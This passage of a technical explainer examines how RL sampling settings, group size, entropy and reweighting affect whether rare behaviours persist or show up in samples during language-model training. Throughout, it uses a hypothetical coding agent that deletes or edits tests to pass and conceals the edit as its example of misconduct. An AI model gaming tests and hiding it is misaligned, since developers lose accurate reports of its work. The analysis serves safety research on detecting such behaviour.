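These figures also leave out the rest of the vocabulary. A model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose one sensible token has 99.9% of the probability and 10,000 stray tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. Each stray token is negligible, but a high temperature raises all of them at once. If the agent needs 200 tokens without a stray one to carry out a deletion, on top of the one-in-10,000 choice to attempt it, the result is:

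| Temperature | Chance of choosing deletion | Total share of stray tokens | Chance of 200 tokens with no stray | Chance of a completed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.9 in a million | 1 in a million | over 99.9% | 1.9 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 82% | 82 in a million |
| 1.2 | 4.6 in 10,000 | 1.4% | 5% | 25 in a million |
| 1.5 | 2.2 in 1,000 | 18% | about 10⁻¹⁷ | practically zero |

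At T = 1.2 the agent chooses deletion more often but completes it less often. If a deletion took only 20 tokens, completed deletions would be 3.5 times as common at T = 1.2 as at T = 1, but still rarer at T = 1.5 than at T = 1. Real models often recover from a stray token, and the chance of one varies by position, so the turning point could be different in practice. But a high temperature is better at bringing out a short insult than a plan to find the hidden tests, edit them and conceal the edit. Samplers trained to produce one kind of bad output avoid this problem because they don't have to make everything else more random.

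Published experiments on training temperature measured correct answers, not misconduct. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a high temperature lowered test accuracy early in training but led to larger gains later, and chose 1.0 over settings such as 0.6. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on programming tasks and found that lower temperatures gave worse results, but high ones sometimes made training unstable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports more stable training at 1.2 than at lower settings. The best setting can also change during a run, so *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) samples each prompt at several temperatures. This might help find misconduct, since short and long misbehaviors are sampled most often at different temperatures.

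### Truncation

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. With p = 0.95, a token with a 96% probability reaches that threshold by itself, so an alternative with a 4% chance never appears. Top-k depends only on rank, so with k = 20 it would keep deletion at one in 10,000 if deletion were the second most likely option.

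*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, trains at top-p 0.95 and validates at top-p 0.7 to make the accuracy scores less noisy. At 0.7, sampling can exclude a token that had a nearly 30% chance of being chosen. The lower setting is reasonable for comparing accuracy, but a developer who used those validation runs to look for misconduct could miss behavior that was common in training. Plyusov and colleagues trained and tested without truncation.

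Truncation acts on individual tokens, so its effect on a rare behavior depends on how likely each required token is. At top-p 0.95, the agent that deletes tests through a single one-in-10,000 choice never does so, and neither does the one with 100 tiny opportunities. The agent that needs four one-in-ten choices is unaffected, because the 90% token at each step falls short of the 95% threshold and the alternative is kept.

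If sampling is truncated in training but not in deployment, the behavior can return in deployment even though training never penalized it directly. Displacement or carry-over may have reduced it, but the training samples can't show by how much. A developer who releases a model's weights doesn't control this mismatch, because anyone who runs the model can choose a different temperature or turn truncation off.

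### Why a middling group size can be worst

Temperature and truncation determine what a single rollout is likely to contain, while group size determines what GRPO can compare it with. Plyusov and colleagues asked how often a group produces an update while missing a rare correct solution. Let μ be the chance that a rollout is correct, and τ the chance that it belongs to a rare subset of the correct solutions. All N rollouts miss that subset with probability (1 − τ)^N. This includes groups that produce no update because every rollout is correct, with probability (μ − τ)^N, or because every rollout is wrong, with probability (1 − μ)^N. Subtracting both gives the tail-miss lemma:

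P(update that misses the rare subset) = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For a task that the model solves half the time, with a rare solution that appears in 2% of rollouts:

| Group size | Chance of an update | Chance of missing the rare solution | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 48% |
| 8 | 99% | 85% | 84% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| 128 | over 99.9% | 8% | 8% |

Groups of two samples nearly always miss the rare solution, but half of them produce no update. Groups of eight produce an update almost every time and usually miss the rare solution, so they keep making the common solutions more likely and the rare one less likely. Groups of 128 nearly always produce an update and usually include the rare solution.

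For a rare penalized behavior, only the chance of missing it matters. If the behavior has probability τ per sample, a group of N samples misses it with probability (1 − τ)^N. This falls steadily as the group grows, so no intermediate group size does worse than a smaller one. But even a group of 128 has a 98.7% chance of missing a deletion that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

Plyusov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated policy with 128,000 possible actions, of which 10,000 were correct. Correct actions started with about 63% of the total probability, and nearly every one had a probability of about six in 100,000. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps at group sizes from 2 to 131,072. Total probability on correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a few of them, and most correct actions lost probability. The correct actions kept essentially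 all of their starting probability throughout the run only at a group size of 131,072, where the lemma gives a miss chance below one in 1,000.

Their experiment with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, covered five group sizes. It used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 gives credit for solutions that rarely appear. The last column measures how far training reduced the probability of 1,263 correct solutions that were already unlikely under the original model, as the average rise in negative log-probability per token:

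| Group size | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Pass@256 on other tasks | Loss on rare correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 0.52 |

The pattern matches the lemma, with maths pass@256 lowest at a group size of eight. A loss of 0.68 means a typical token in those solutions became about half as likely, so an exact solution hundreds of tokens long became far less likely. The sweep used only one model, and the lemma doesn't predict which group size will be worst on real tasks. In a separate maze experiment, pass@k also fell early in training even though each maze had only one correct path, so competition between solutions to the same problem isn't the whole explanation.

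F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ, so groups with many correct answers contribute less to the update. With groups of eight, it raised maths pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. Pass@1 also rose.

That helps rare correct answers, but the formula weakens the penalty for rare misconduct on easy tasks. Suppose 15 rollouts repair the fault and one deletes the test, and the checker marks the deletion as a failure. At γ = 0.5, the starting value Plyusov and colleagues recommend, the group's weight is (1/16)^0.5, or one quarter, so the deletion's advantage shrinks from −3.87 to −0.97. They measured only correct answers, so the effect on unwanted behavior is untested.

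### Hundreds of rollouts per prompt

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, took the direct route and raised the group size from 16 to 512. They started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps:

| Further training | Time | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Groups of 16 | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
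| Groups of 512 | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| Groups of 512 | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The gains are small but consistent. The larger groups also made better use of the hardware, nearly doubling the number of samples per second. The share of samples from groups with mixed results rose from 41% to 62%. The language-model experiment tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so it can't show a dip in that range. The learning rate and the number of prompts per step changed along with the group size.

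Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of larger groups with a one-step calculation. Updates from sampled outputs always raise the total probability of correct outputs, but the effect on unsampled outputs can raise or lower it. An output with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to this second effect on average, where N is the group size. For a given N, the contribution is largest near p = 2/(N + 2), which is about 11% for a group of 16 and 0.4% for a group of 512. At p = one in 10,000, the contribution is already tiny, and going from 16 to 512 rollouts reduces it by only 5%. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect larger groups to change what happens to an unsampled deletion that rare.

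Whether large groups help developers find misconduct depends on how it is spread across tasks. Before filtering, the 134-hour run with groups of 16 produced 10.4 million samples from about 652,000 prompt draws, while the 123-hour run with groups of 512 produced 14.1 million samples from about 27,500 draws. If the agent had a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a test on every task, the samples would contain about 10 deletions on average with small groups and 14 with large ones. But if it always deleted tests on one task in 100,000 and never on the others, the chance of never drawing such a task would be 0.1% with small groups and 76% with large ones, assuming independent draws. Liu and colleagues measured only correct answers, so these misconduct figures are calculations from their sample counts, not experimental results.

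### Entropy collapse

As training makes common successful outputs more common, the policy tries fewer alternatives. Researchers track this with entropy, H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, usually averaged over tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that without intervention, entropy drops sharply early in training while performance levels off. They fitted the relation R = −a·e^H + b, where R is performance on test problems and a and b are constants. Under this relation, performance can't exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy, so a policy whose entropy falls close to zero early in training has little room left to improve.

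Entropy is a poor measure of how often a very rare behavior occurs. In a two-way choice, an option with a one-in-10,000 chance adds only about 0.001 to the entropy, so developers could hold average entropy steady while the behavior became ten times rarer or several times more common.

Entropy collapse can also make a disposition look weaker than it is. Suppose training only sharpens the distribution, by as much as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would. The single-choice agent's deletion rate then falls from one in 10,000 attempts to about two in a million, even though no deletion was penalized. Sampling at T = 1.43 would restore the original rate. Real collapse is less uniform, but if the deletion rate recovers at a higher temperature, its fall is weak evidence that training has removed the habit.

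Raising the training temperature doesn't reliably prevent entropy collapse. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that successful samples drawn at high temperature increased entropy, but failed ones made it collapse faster. A developer who raises the temperature to find deletions and then penalizes them adds such failures, and may lose some of the variety that exposed the deletions. Larger groups don't solve the problem either, since He and colleagues found that batch and group size had only minor effects on entropy. Reusing old samples for several updates sped up the collapse.

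### Bonuses and protected tokens

An entropy bonus adds a small reward for keeping the distribution spread out. It helped in some maths experiments and did serious harm in others. Plyusov and colleagues raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.5% with a bonus of weight 0.001 and groups of eight. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a weight of 0.002 with other models and reported that average accuracy fell from 57.4% to 50.4% at 14 billion parameters and from 48.6% to 23.3% at 32 billion. The models and training setups differ, so the weight alone may not explain the gap. But He and colleagues also found the bonus highly sensitive to its weight and to the training data, and they adjusted the weight during training to keep entropy above a target.

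Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to irrelevant tokens. Their bonus made words such as "cost" and "fine" more likely in the middle of mathematical reasoning. GRPO training suppresses useful words such as "wait" and "however" when they are unlikely alternatives, and the bonus did not bring them back. Such a bonus might make a rare deletion appear in the samples, but like a high temperature, it can't make coherent alternatives more likely without also making noise more likely.

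Cui and colleagues proposed more selective methods, based on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when this covariance is positive, for example when likely tokens get above-average advantages. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a few high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to the probabilities of such tokens. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods in an open-source training library, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model had average maths scores of 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov.

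Later results are mixed, and higher entropy did not reliably mean better performance. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Clip-Cov kept entropy within a steady range during an agent's training after other attempts had failed. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), accuracy in one Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, while a different method kept 71.0% accuracy with entropy close to zero.

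These methods could interfere with penalties for rare misconduct. An unlikely token with a strongly negative advantage has a high covariance, because its log-probability and advantage are both below average. For a one-in-10,000 token with an advantage of −3.87, the product is around 35. KL-Cov targets the highest values, so it would resist the update that makes deletion less likely. Clip-Cov might not affect that update, since *What Broke & Why* set an upper bound of 5 on the covariances it clips.

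Lp-Reg, a method from Huang and colleagues, protects unlikely tokens more directly. It acts on a token only if it is among the least likely 1% or so in the batch, has at least 2% of the probability of the most likely candidate at that point, and belongs to a rollout with a negative advantage. It then penalizes the policy for pushing that token's probability toward zero. Training collapsed without the 2% threshold. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the full method reached an average maths accuracy of 60.2%, against 57.5% for the next-best method.

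Under these rules, Lp-Reg does not protect a deletion that depends on a single token with a one-in-10,000 probability, because the token falls below the threshold. If the deletion begins with a token at 3% probability, it could qualify for protection, which would partly shield it from the penalty. Huang and colleagues tested Lp-Reg only on mathematics, where a wrong answer may contain a line of reasoning worth keeping. In an agent's failed episodes, the same rule could preserve the first step of a deletion as readily as the first step of a better repair.

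## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning mainly reweights what the base model already does

Reinforcement learning may raise a model's score by making answers the model could already produce more likely, or by teaching it answers it practically never produced before. Researchers call the first case reweighting or sharpening, and they disagree about how much of the improvement it explains. This matters for the coding agent because, if training mainly reweights, penalizing the agent for deleting tests makes deletion less likely but leaves the agent able to do it. The experiments used maths, programming and search problems, where a program can check thousands of samples. They measured correct answers, so their results may not apply to misconduct.

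### What pass@k measures

These experiments compare a trained model with its base model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The usual yardstick is again pass@k, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for the chance of a sighting. In practice, researchers draw n samples per problem, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

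1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong.

Pass@k at a large k mostly measures how many problems the model has more than roughly a 1/k chance of solving, which are the ones it can practically solve by repeated sampling. It can rank models in the opposite order from pass@1. Suppose one model always solves 60% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance of solving each of 90% of them and no chance on the rest. The first has a pass@1 of 60% and the second 4.5%. But the second overtakes the first at k = 22 and reaches 90% by k = 256, while the first stays at 60%. If training turned the second model into the first, pass@1 would rise thirteenfold, but the model could no longer solve a third of the problems it could solve before.

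### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found something similar in real models. They compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) against the same models after GRPO training on maths problems. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on small competition sets. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then moved ahead. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Results on programming and on geometry problems with diagrams followed the same pattern.

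They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solvable within 256 attempts (pass@256) slowly fell. Pass@256 fell most in the later steps. Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained about three points of accuracy on new problems and lost more than four points of pass@256.

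The crossing is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same new problems, three scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 and three slightly below. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six scored slightly above it. So moderate training can leave coverage roughly unchanged.

Results on individual problems are clearer than the averages. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both solved the same 19, so the trained model solved one problem that the base model didn't and missed four that it did.

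Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy about the same but gave a much lower pass@128, which is surprising because the penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to its starting distribution. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 helped a little, which fits the group-size experiments of Plyusov and colleagues.

### Ideal reweighting would lose nothing

Wu and colleagues worked out what pure reweighting would do. Let c be the base model's chance of answering a question correctly, and suppose training raises that chance to ρ while moving the distribution as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. Then training multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor and that of every incorrect output by another:

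correct outputs: ρ / c

incorrect outputs: (1 − ρ) / (1 − c)

Two correct solutions keep their relative probabilities, however rare one of them is. No output's probability drops to zero unless ρ reaches 1, and pass@k cannot fall at any k. If the checker counts a deletion as a failure, the second factor reduces deletions proportionally, as described earlier. They become eight times rarer as repairs rise from 60% to 95% of attempts.

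So the crossing curves can't come from ideal reweighting. Real training also makes some correct answers much less likely, even though the checker never penalizes a correct answer. One likely cause is that a group of rollouts can reinforce common solutions while missing a rare one, as the tail-miss lemma describes. Another is that an update on one problem changes the weights used for all the others.

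### Counting problems gained and lost

To measure the losses, Wu and colleagues sorted the problems in several benchmarks by which models solved them at least once. Most models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each maths problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each problem of other kinds. OLMo was tested only on maths, with 256 attempts at each problem. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

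| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Gained, as a share of what the base model missed | Lost, as a share of what the base model solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
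| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. But most of the base models already solved at least three quarters of the problems, so more problems could be lost than gained. Five of the seven models gained a larger share of the problems their base model couldn't solve than they lost of the problems it could.

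That comparison has its own bias. If someone sampled the same model twice, a few borderline problems would appear solved in only one run by chance, split about evenly between the two runs. So a model that training had not changed would show about as many gains as losses, and its rate of gain would look higher because it had fewer unsolved problems than solved ones. Compared with an even split, the losses for ProRL are far too large to be luck. For Phi-4, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 would occur by chance about one time in three.

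The losses can build up during training. Wu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model during one DAPO run, giving it 256 attempts at each Olympiad-level problem. At step 30 the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. By step 300 it had gained 5 and lost 61.

On some tasks, the base model did much better than the ProRL model when both had many attempts. In a puzzle task called power_function, the base model was right 47% of the time with one attempt and solved every problem within 32. The ProRL model was right 62% of the time with one attempt and solved 90% of the problems within eight, but it had solved no more than that after 1,024. Its success rate on the remaining tenth was therefore probably below 0.3%, while the base model solved those problems within 32 attempts. This suggests that, on those problems, outputs the checker would have rewarded became roughly ten or more times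 rarer.

### How much of the loss comes from the sampler

Both teams sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so their counts describe a truncated policy. In a two-way choice, an option with a 14% chance at temperature 1 falls just below 5% at temperature 0.6. Top-p then removes it entirely if the sampler applies the temperature first, as samplers usually do. Some lost solutions may therefore have disappeared from the samples after training caused only a modest shift in the model's probabilities.

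Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its outputs had about the same entropy as the base model's, and its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Wu and colleagues measured perplexity, which doesn't depend on sampling. It is the inverse of the average probability a model gives each token of a fixed text. On the AIME 2024 problems that only the base model solved, solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 had a perplexity of 1.70 under the base model and 2.12 under ProRL. The average token was about a fifth less likely under ProRL, which compounds to a very large drop over a whole solution. On Olympiad-level problems that only ProRL solved, perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Because another model wrote these texts, they are only stand-ins for the lost solutions.

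The same study shows that token entropy is a poor guide to how varied a model's answers remain. The entropy of ProRL's final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, even though its wording became more varied, with average token entropy rising from 0.44 to 0.52.

### Which decisions training changes

Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at what training changes inside a response.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They then gave the base model 64 attempts at each:

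| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The result is less decisive than it sounds, because "wrong before training" meant wrong under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely token. When it sampled, the base model already solved these problems almost a quarter of the time, so none of them was good evidence that training had added a new ability. The table does show how misleading a single greedy answer can be about what a model can do. A developer who tests for misconduct with one greedy run per task could be misled in the same way.

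In other experiments, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In a related model, the features that grew most during training related to arithmetic operators, line breaks and the delimiters around answers. When they added those features to the base model's activity without training it, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Most of the early improvement therefore came from presenting answers in a form the grader accepted. But after 2,000 more training steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than presentation.

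Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 harder problems from AIME, where reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They first tried the simplest kind of reweighting, sharpening the base model's distribution over entire responses, which is similar to lowering the temperature. This gave no consistent improvement on AIME, although it helped a little on easier problems.

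They then let the base model write the response and replaced a token only when the two models disagreed about the most likely next one:

| Method | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% |
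| Trained model | 19.3% |

Replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's produced about 90% of the improvement. A few early token choices can change the rest of a response, and the responses with replacements were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

The procedure only identifies tokens that were not the base model's first choice, so the paper's subtitle, which describes "a few decisions the base model would not make", may be too strong. The base model might still have given many of these tokens a 10% or 30% chance. The results therefore fit selective reweighting, in which training changes the odds at certain points and leaves most of the text alone, but not uniform sharpening.

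With 256 attempts, the model with replacements solved 67.5% of the problems, and the fully trained model solved 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues kept nearly all of the trained model's accuracy with better coverage, so training did not have to reduce coverage as much as it did to reach about that accuracy. Running two models at every step takes too much computation for ordinary use, but the comparison agrees with the calculation that ideal reweighting would lose nothing.

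### The case that training adds something new

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a project led by NVIDIA researchers. Its 2025 paper, *Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models*, argues that most experiments stop too early. The ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the penalty's reference model. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team reported solutions that it could not reach by sampling the base model, with the largest gains where that model had struggled.

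Some of the evidence for this comes from Wu and colleagues, four of whom are also authors of the ProRL paper. In their tests, ProRL kept a lead at the largest k they tried on three puzzle tasks:

| Puzzle task | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k tested | Base model at that k | ProRL at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| arc_1d | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
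| graph_color_vertex20 | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100.0% |

The boxnet result is the hardest to explain as only reweighting answers that the base model could already produce in a practical number of attempts, because the gap was wider after 16,384 attempts than after one. The benchmark totals, in which ProRL lost 163 or 175 problems, exclude the boxnet puzzles, which come from a collection that ProRL trained on.

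ProRL still lost far more problems than it gained on the other benchmarks, and it fell behind the base model on three other puzzle tasks, including power_function. On graph_color_vertex20, the base model's curve was still rising at 4,096 attempts, so its correct answers were rare but not absent. Formatting may also explain part of ProRL's lead, because ProRL had learned the puzzles' answer format during training, while Wu and colleagues had to clean up many of the base model's answers before the checker would accept them. Prolonged training can evidently bring some answers into practical support and push others out in the same run.

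#### Agents that use tools

An agent that searches for information is limited by both the number of attempts it gets and the number of times it can act within each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore proposed PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may include up to T rounds of interaction. Some questions require a chain of searches. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent has to look up who the director is and then search for their nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets.

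They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on 200 questions and compared it with the base model, allowing 64 attempts of up to five rounds:

| Type of question (100 each) | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no search tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

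On the dependent searches, the two agents performed almost equally well at small k, and the trained one did better as k grew, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in maths. Training on the same questions by imitating expert examples reduced the number of solvable dependent-search questions from 77 to 73, whereas reinforcement learning increased it.

The numbers are small. Training included no maths, yet three maths problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, which suggests how noisy the counts are. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 1, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in five. Combining the two search categories gives 10 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 25. The budget of 64 attempts is also small, since base models often need hundreds to catch up in maths. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary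 by what it could solve with unlimited attempts, but a softmax policy sampled without truncation could eventually produce almost any answer, so their data show only what the agent can solve in practice within 64 attempts. They also describe the mechanism as reweighting, with training favoring existing strategies that led to better use of the retrieved text.

Wu and colleagues trained one maths model on the same data in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates written examples, kept or raised pass@256 on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it on four. For dependent searches, however, it was imitation that made the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Whether reinforcement learning narrows practical support therefore seems to depend on the task and the examples as well as the algorithm.

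#### Help from a teacher

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this to decide where a model needs help. They gave it 256 attempts at each problem and sorted the problems by when the first correct answer appeared. They then selected ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that were just beyond its reach. A teacher model wrote solutions to these problems, and they briefly fine-tuned the model on the solutions before running GRPO. They did this for three rounds.

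Across five models, this curriculum used very few examples and raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base model, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher supplied the reasoning that the model lacked, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find that reasoning unaided. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. The curriculum result supports the narrower conclusion that a little outside material can get a model to produce a behavior sometimes, and reinforcement learning can then make it common.

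#### Combining skills

Wu and colleagues suggest that practical support can also grow when training makes a model more reliable at each step of a task. A model may be able to do every step and still rarely get them all right in one attempt. If it gets each step of a five-step puzzle right 10% of the time, it solves one puzzle in 100,000. If training on other puzzles raises that rate to 50%, it solves one in 32, even if the full solution never appeared in a rollout.

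They hypothesize that this explains ProRL's gains, but their data can't distinguish it from better formatting. It would be a form of carry-over, since the model practices the steps elsewhere. For anyone who samples a few thousand times, a change from one in 100,000 to one in 32 is a new ability, even though every solution had a nonzero probability before.

The same arithmetic applies to misconduct that takes several steps. To hide a deleted test, an agent might need to find the test file, edit it, keep the rest of the suite running and describe the change plausibly. Ordinary training makes the agent better at each step. Multi-step cheating could therefore become much more likely during a run in which it never appeared.

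### Lucky answers

A correct final answer doesn't prove correct reasoning, and lucky guesses become more likely as the number of attempts, k, grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Base models give more varied answers, so luck should favor them and may explain some of their lead at large k.

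Tu and colleagues describe CoT-pass@k, a stricter measure that Wen and colleagues proposed. It counts an answer only if the written reasoning is also valid, and it often shows larger gains from reinforcement learning than pass@k does. If a base model reaches many of its rare correct answers through invalid reasoning, it couldn't usefully solve those problems to begin with, so losing those answers after training doesn't make it less capable.

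Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves. They examined problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts:

| Problems solved in fewer than 5% of attempts | Base model: at least one valid solution | Trained model: at least one valid solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after removing easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
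| Geometry with diagrams | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME check, where luck is the biggest worry, covers only six problems per model. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which provide better evidence because an answer has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is very unlikely. Luck therefore probably inflates the base models' scores on some maths benchmarks but can't explain the whole pattern. The stricter measure also has a weakness, because a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached the answer, as Tu and colleagues note.

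### From correct answers to unwanted dispositions

None of these experiments tried to remove misconduct, so what follows is inference. If training mostly reweights, it should make a disposition less likely without eliminating it. Under the ideal formula, a deletion that the checker counts as a failure becomes rarer by the same factor as every other failure, and it disappears only if the agent never fails. A separate penalty would make it rarer still but would not bring its probability to zero.

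In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, forcing one opening word recovered about a third of the accuracy gain from training. If a few tokens account for most of what training changes, a penalty for deleting tests might act mainly when the agent decides whether to open the test file. A prompt that took the agent past that decision, for example by telling it to begin by editing the tests, might then restore much of the old deletion rate. Whether a forced opening could undo a penalty in this way is untested.

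The vanished correct answers are evidence for the opposite. No checker penalized them for being correct, yet some became at least several times rarer. A deletion that training never samples could fade in the same way, but a developer can't count on it, because nothing in these results suggests that training removes bad outputs more readily than good ones. The published counts also don't show how likely a rare behavior is to survive. Most solvable problems remained solvable, but many of those were easy for the base model, and the totals don't separate them from the ones it solved once in thousands of attempts.

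"Lost" is also a weaker standard here than a safety team would need. By the 3/n rule, a model that fails 8,192 times in a row may still have a success rate as high as one in 2,700. An agent that deleted tests at that rate would do so about 370 times in a million episodes.

Misconduct may not behave as correct answers do. A correct solution to a hard problem is rare because many steps have to go right, so small changes in the weights can easily break it. Deleting a test is easy, so if an agent seldom does it, that is more likely because the agent has little tendency to do it or because the situations that prompt it are uncommon. A behavior that takes one short command may therefore survive changes that would ruin a long proof.

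A disposition may also be shared across more tasks than the solution to one problem is, which would strengthen carry-over in both directions. A maths benchmark provides little evidence about this because each problem has its own solution.

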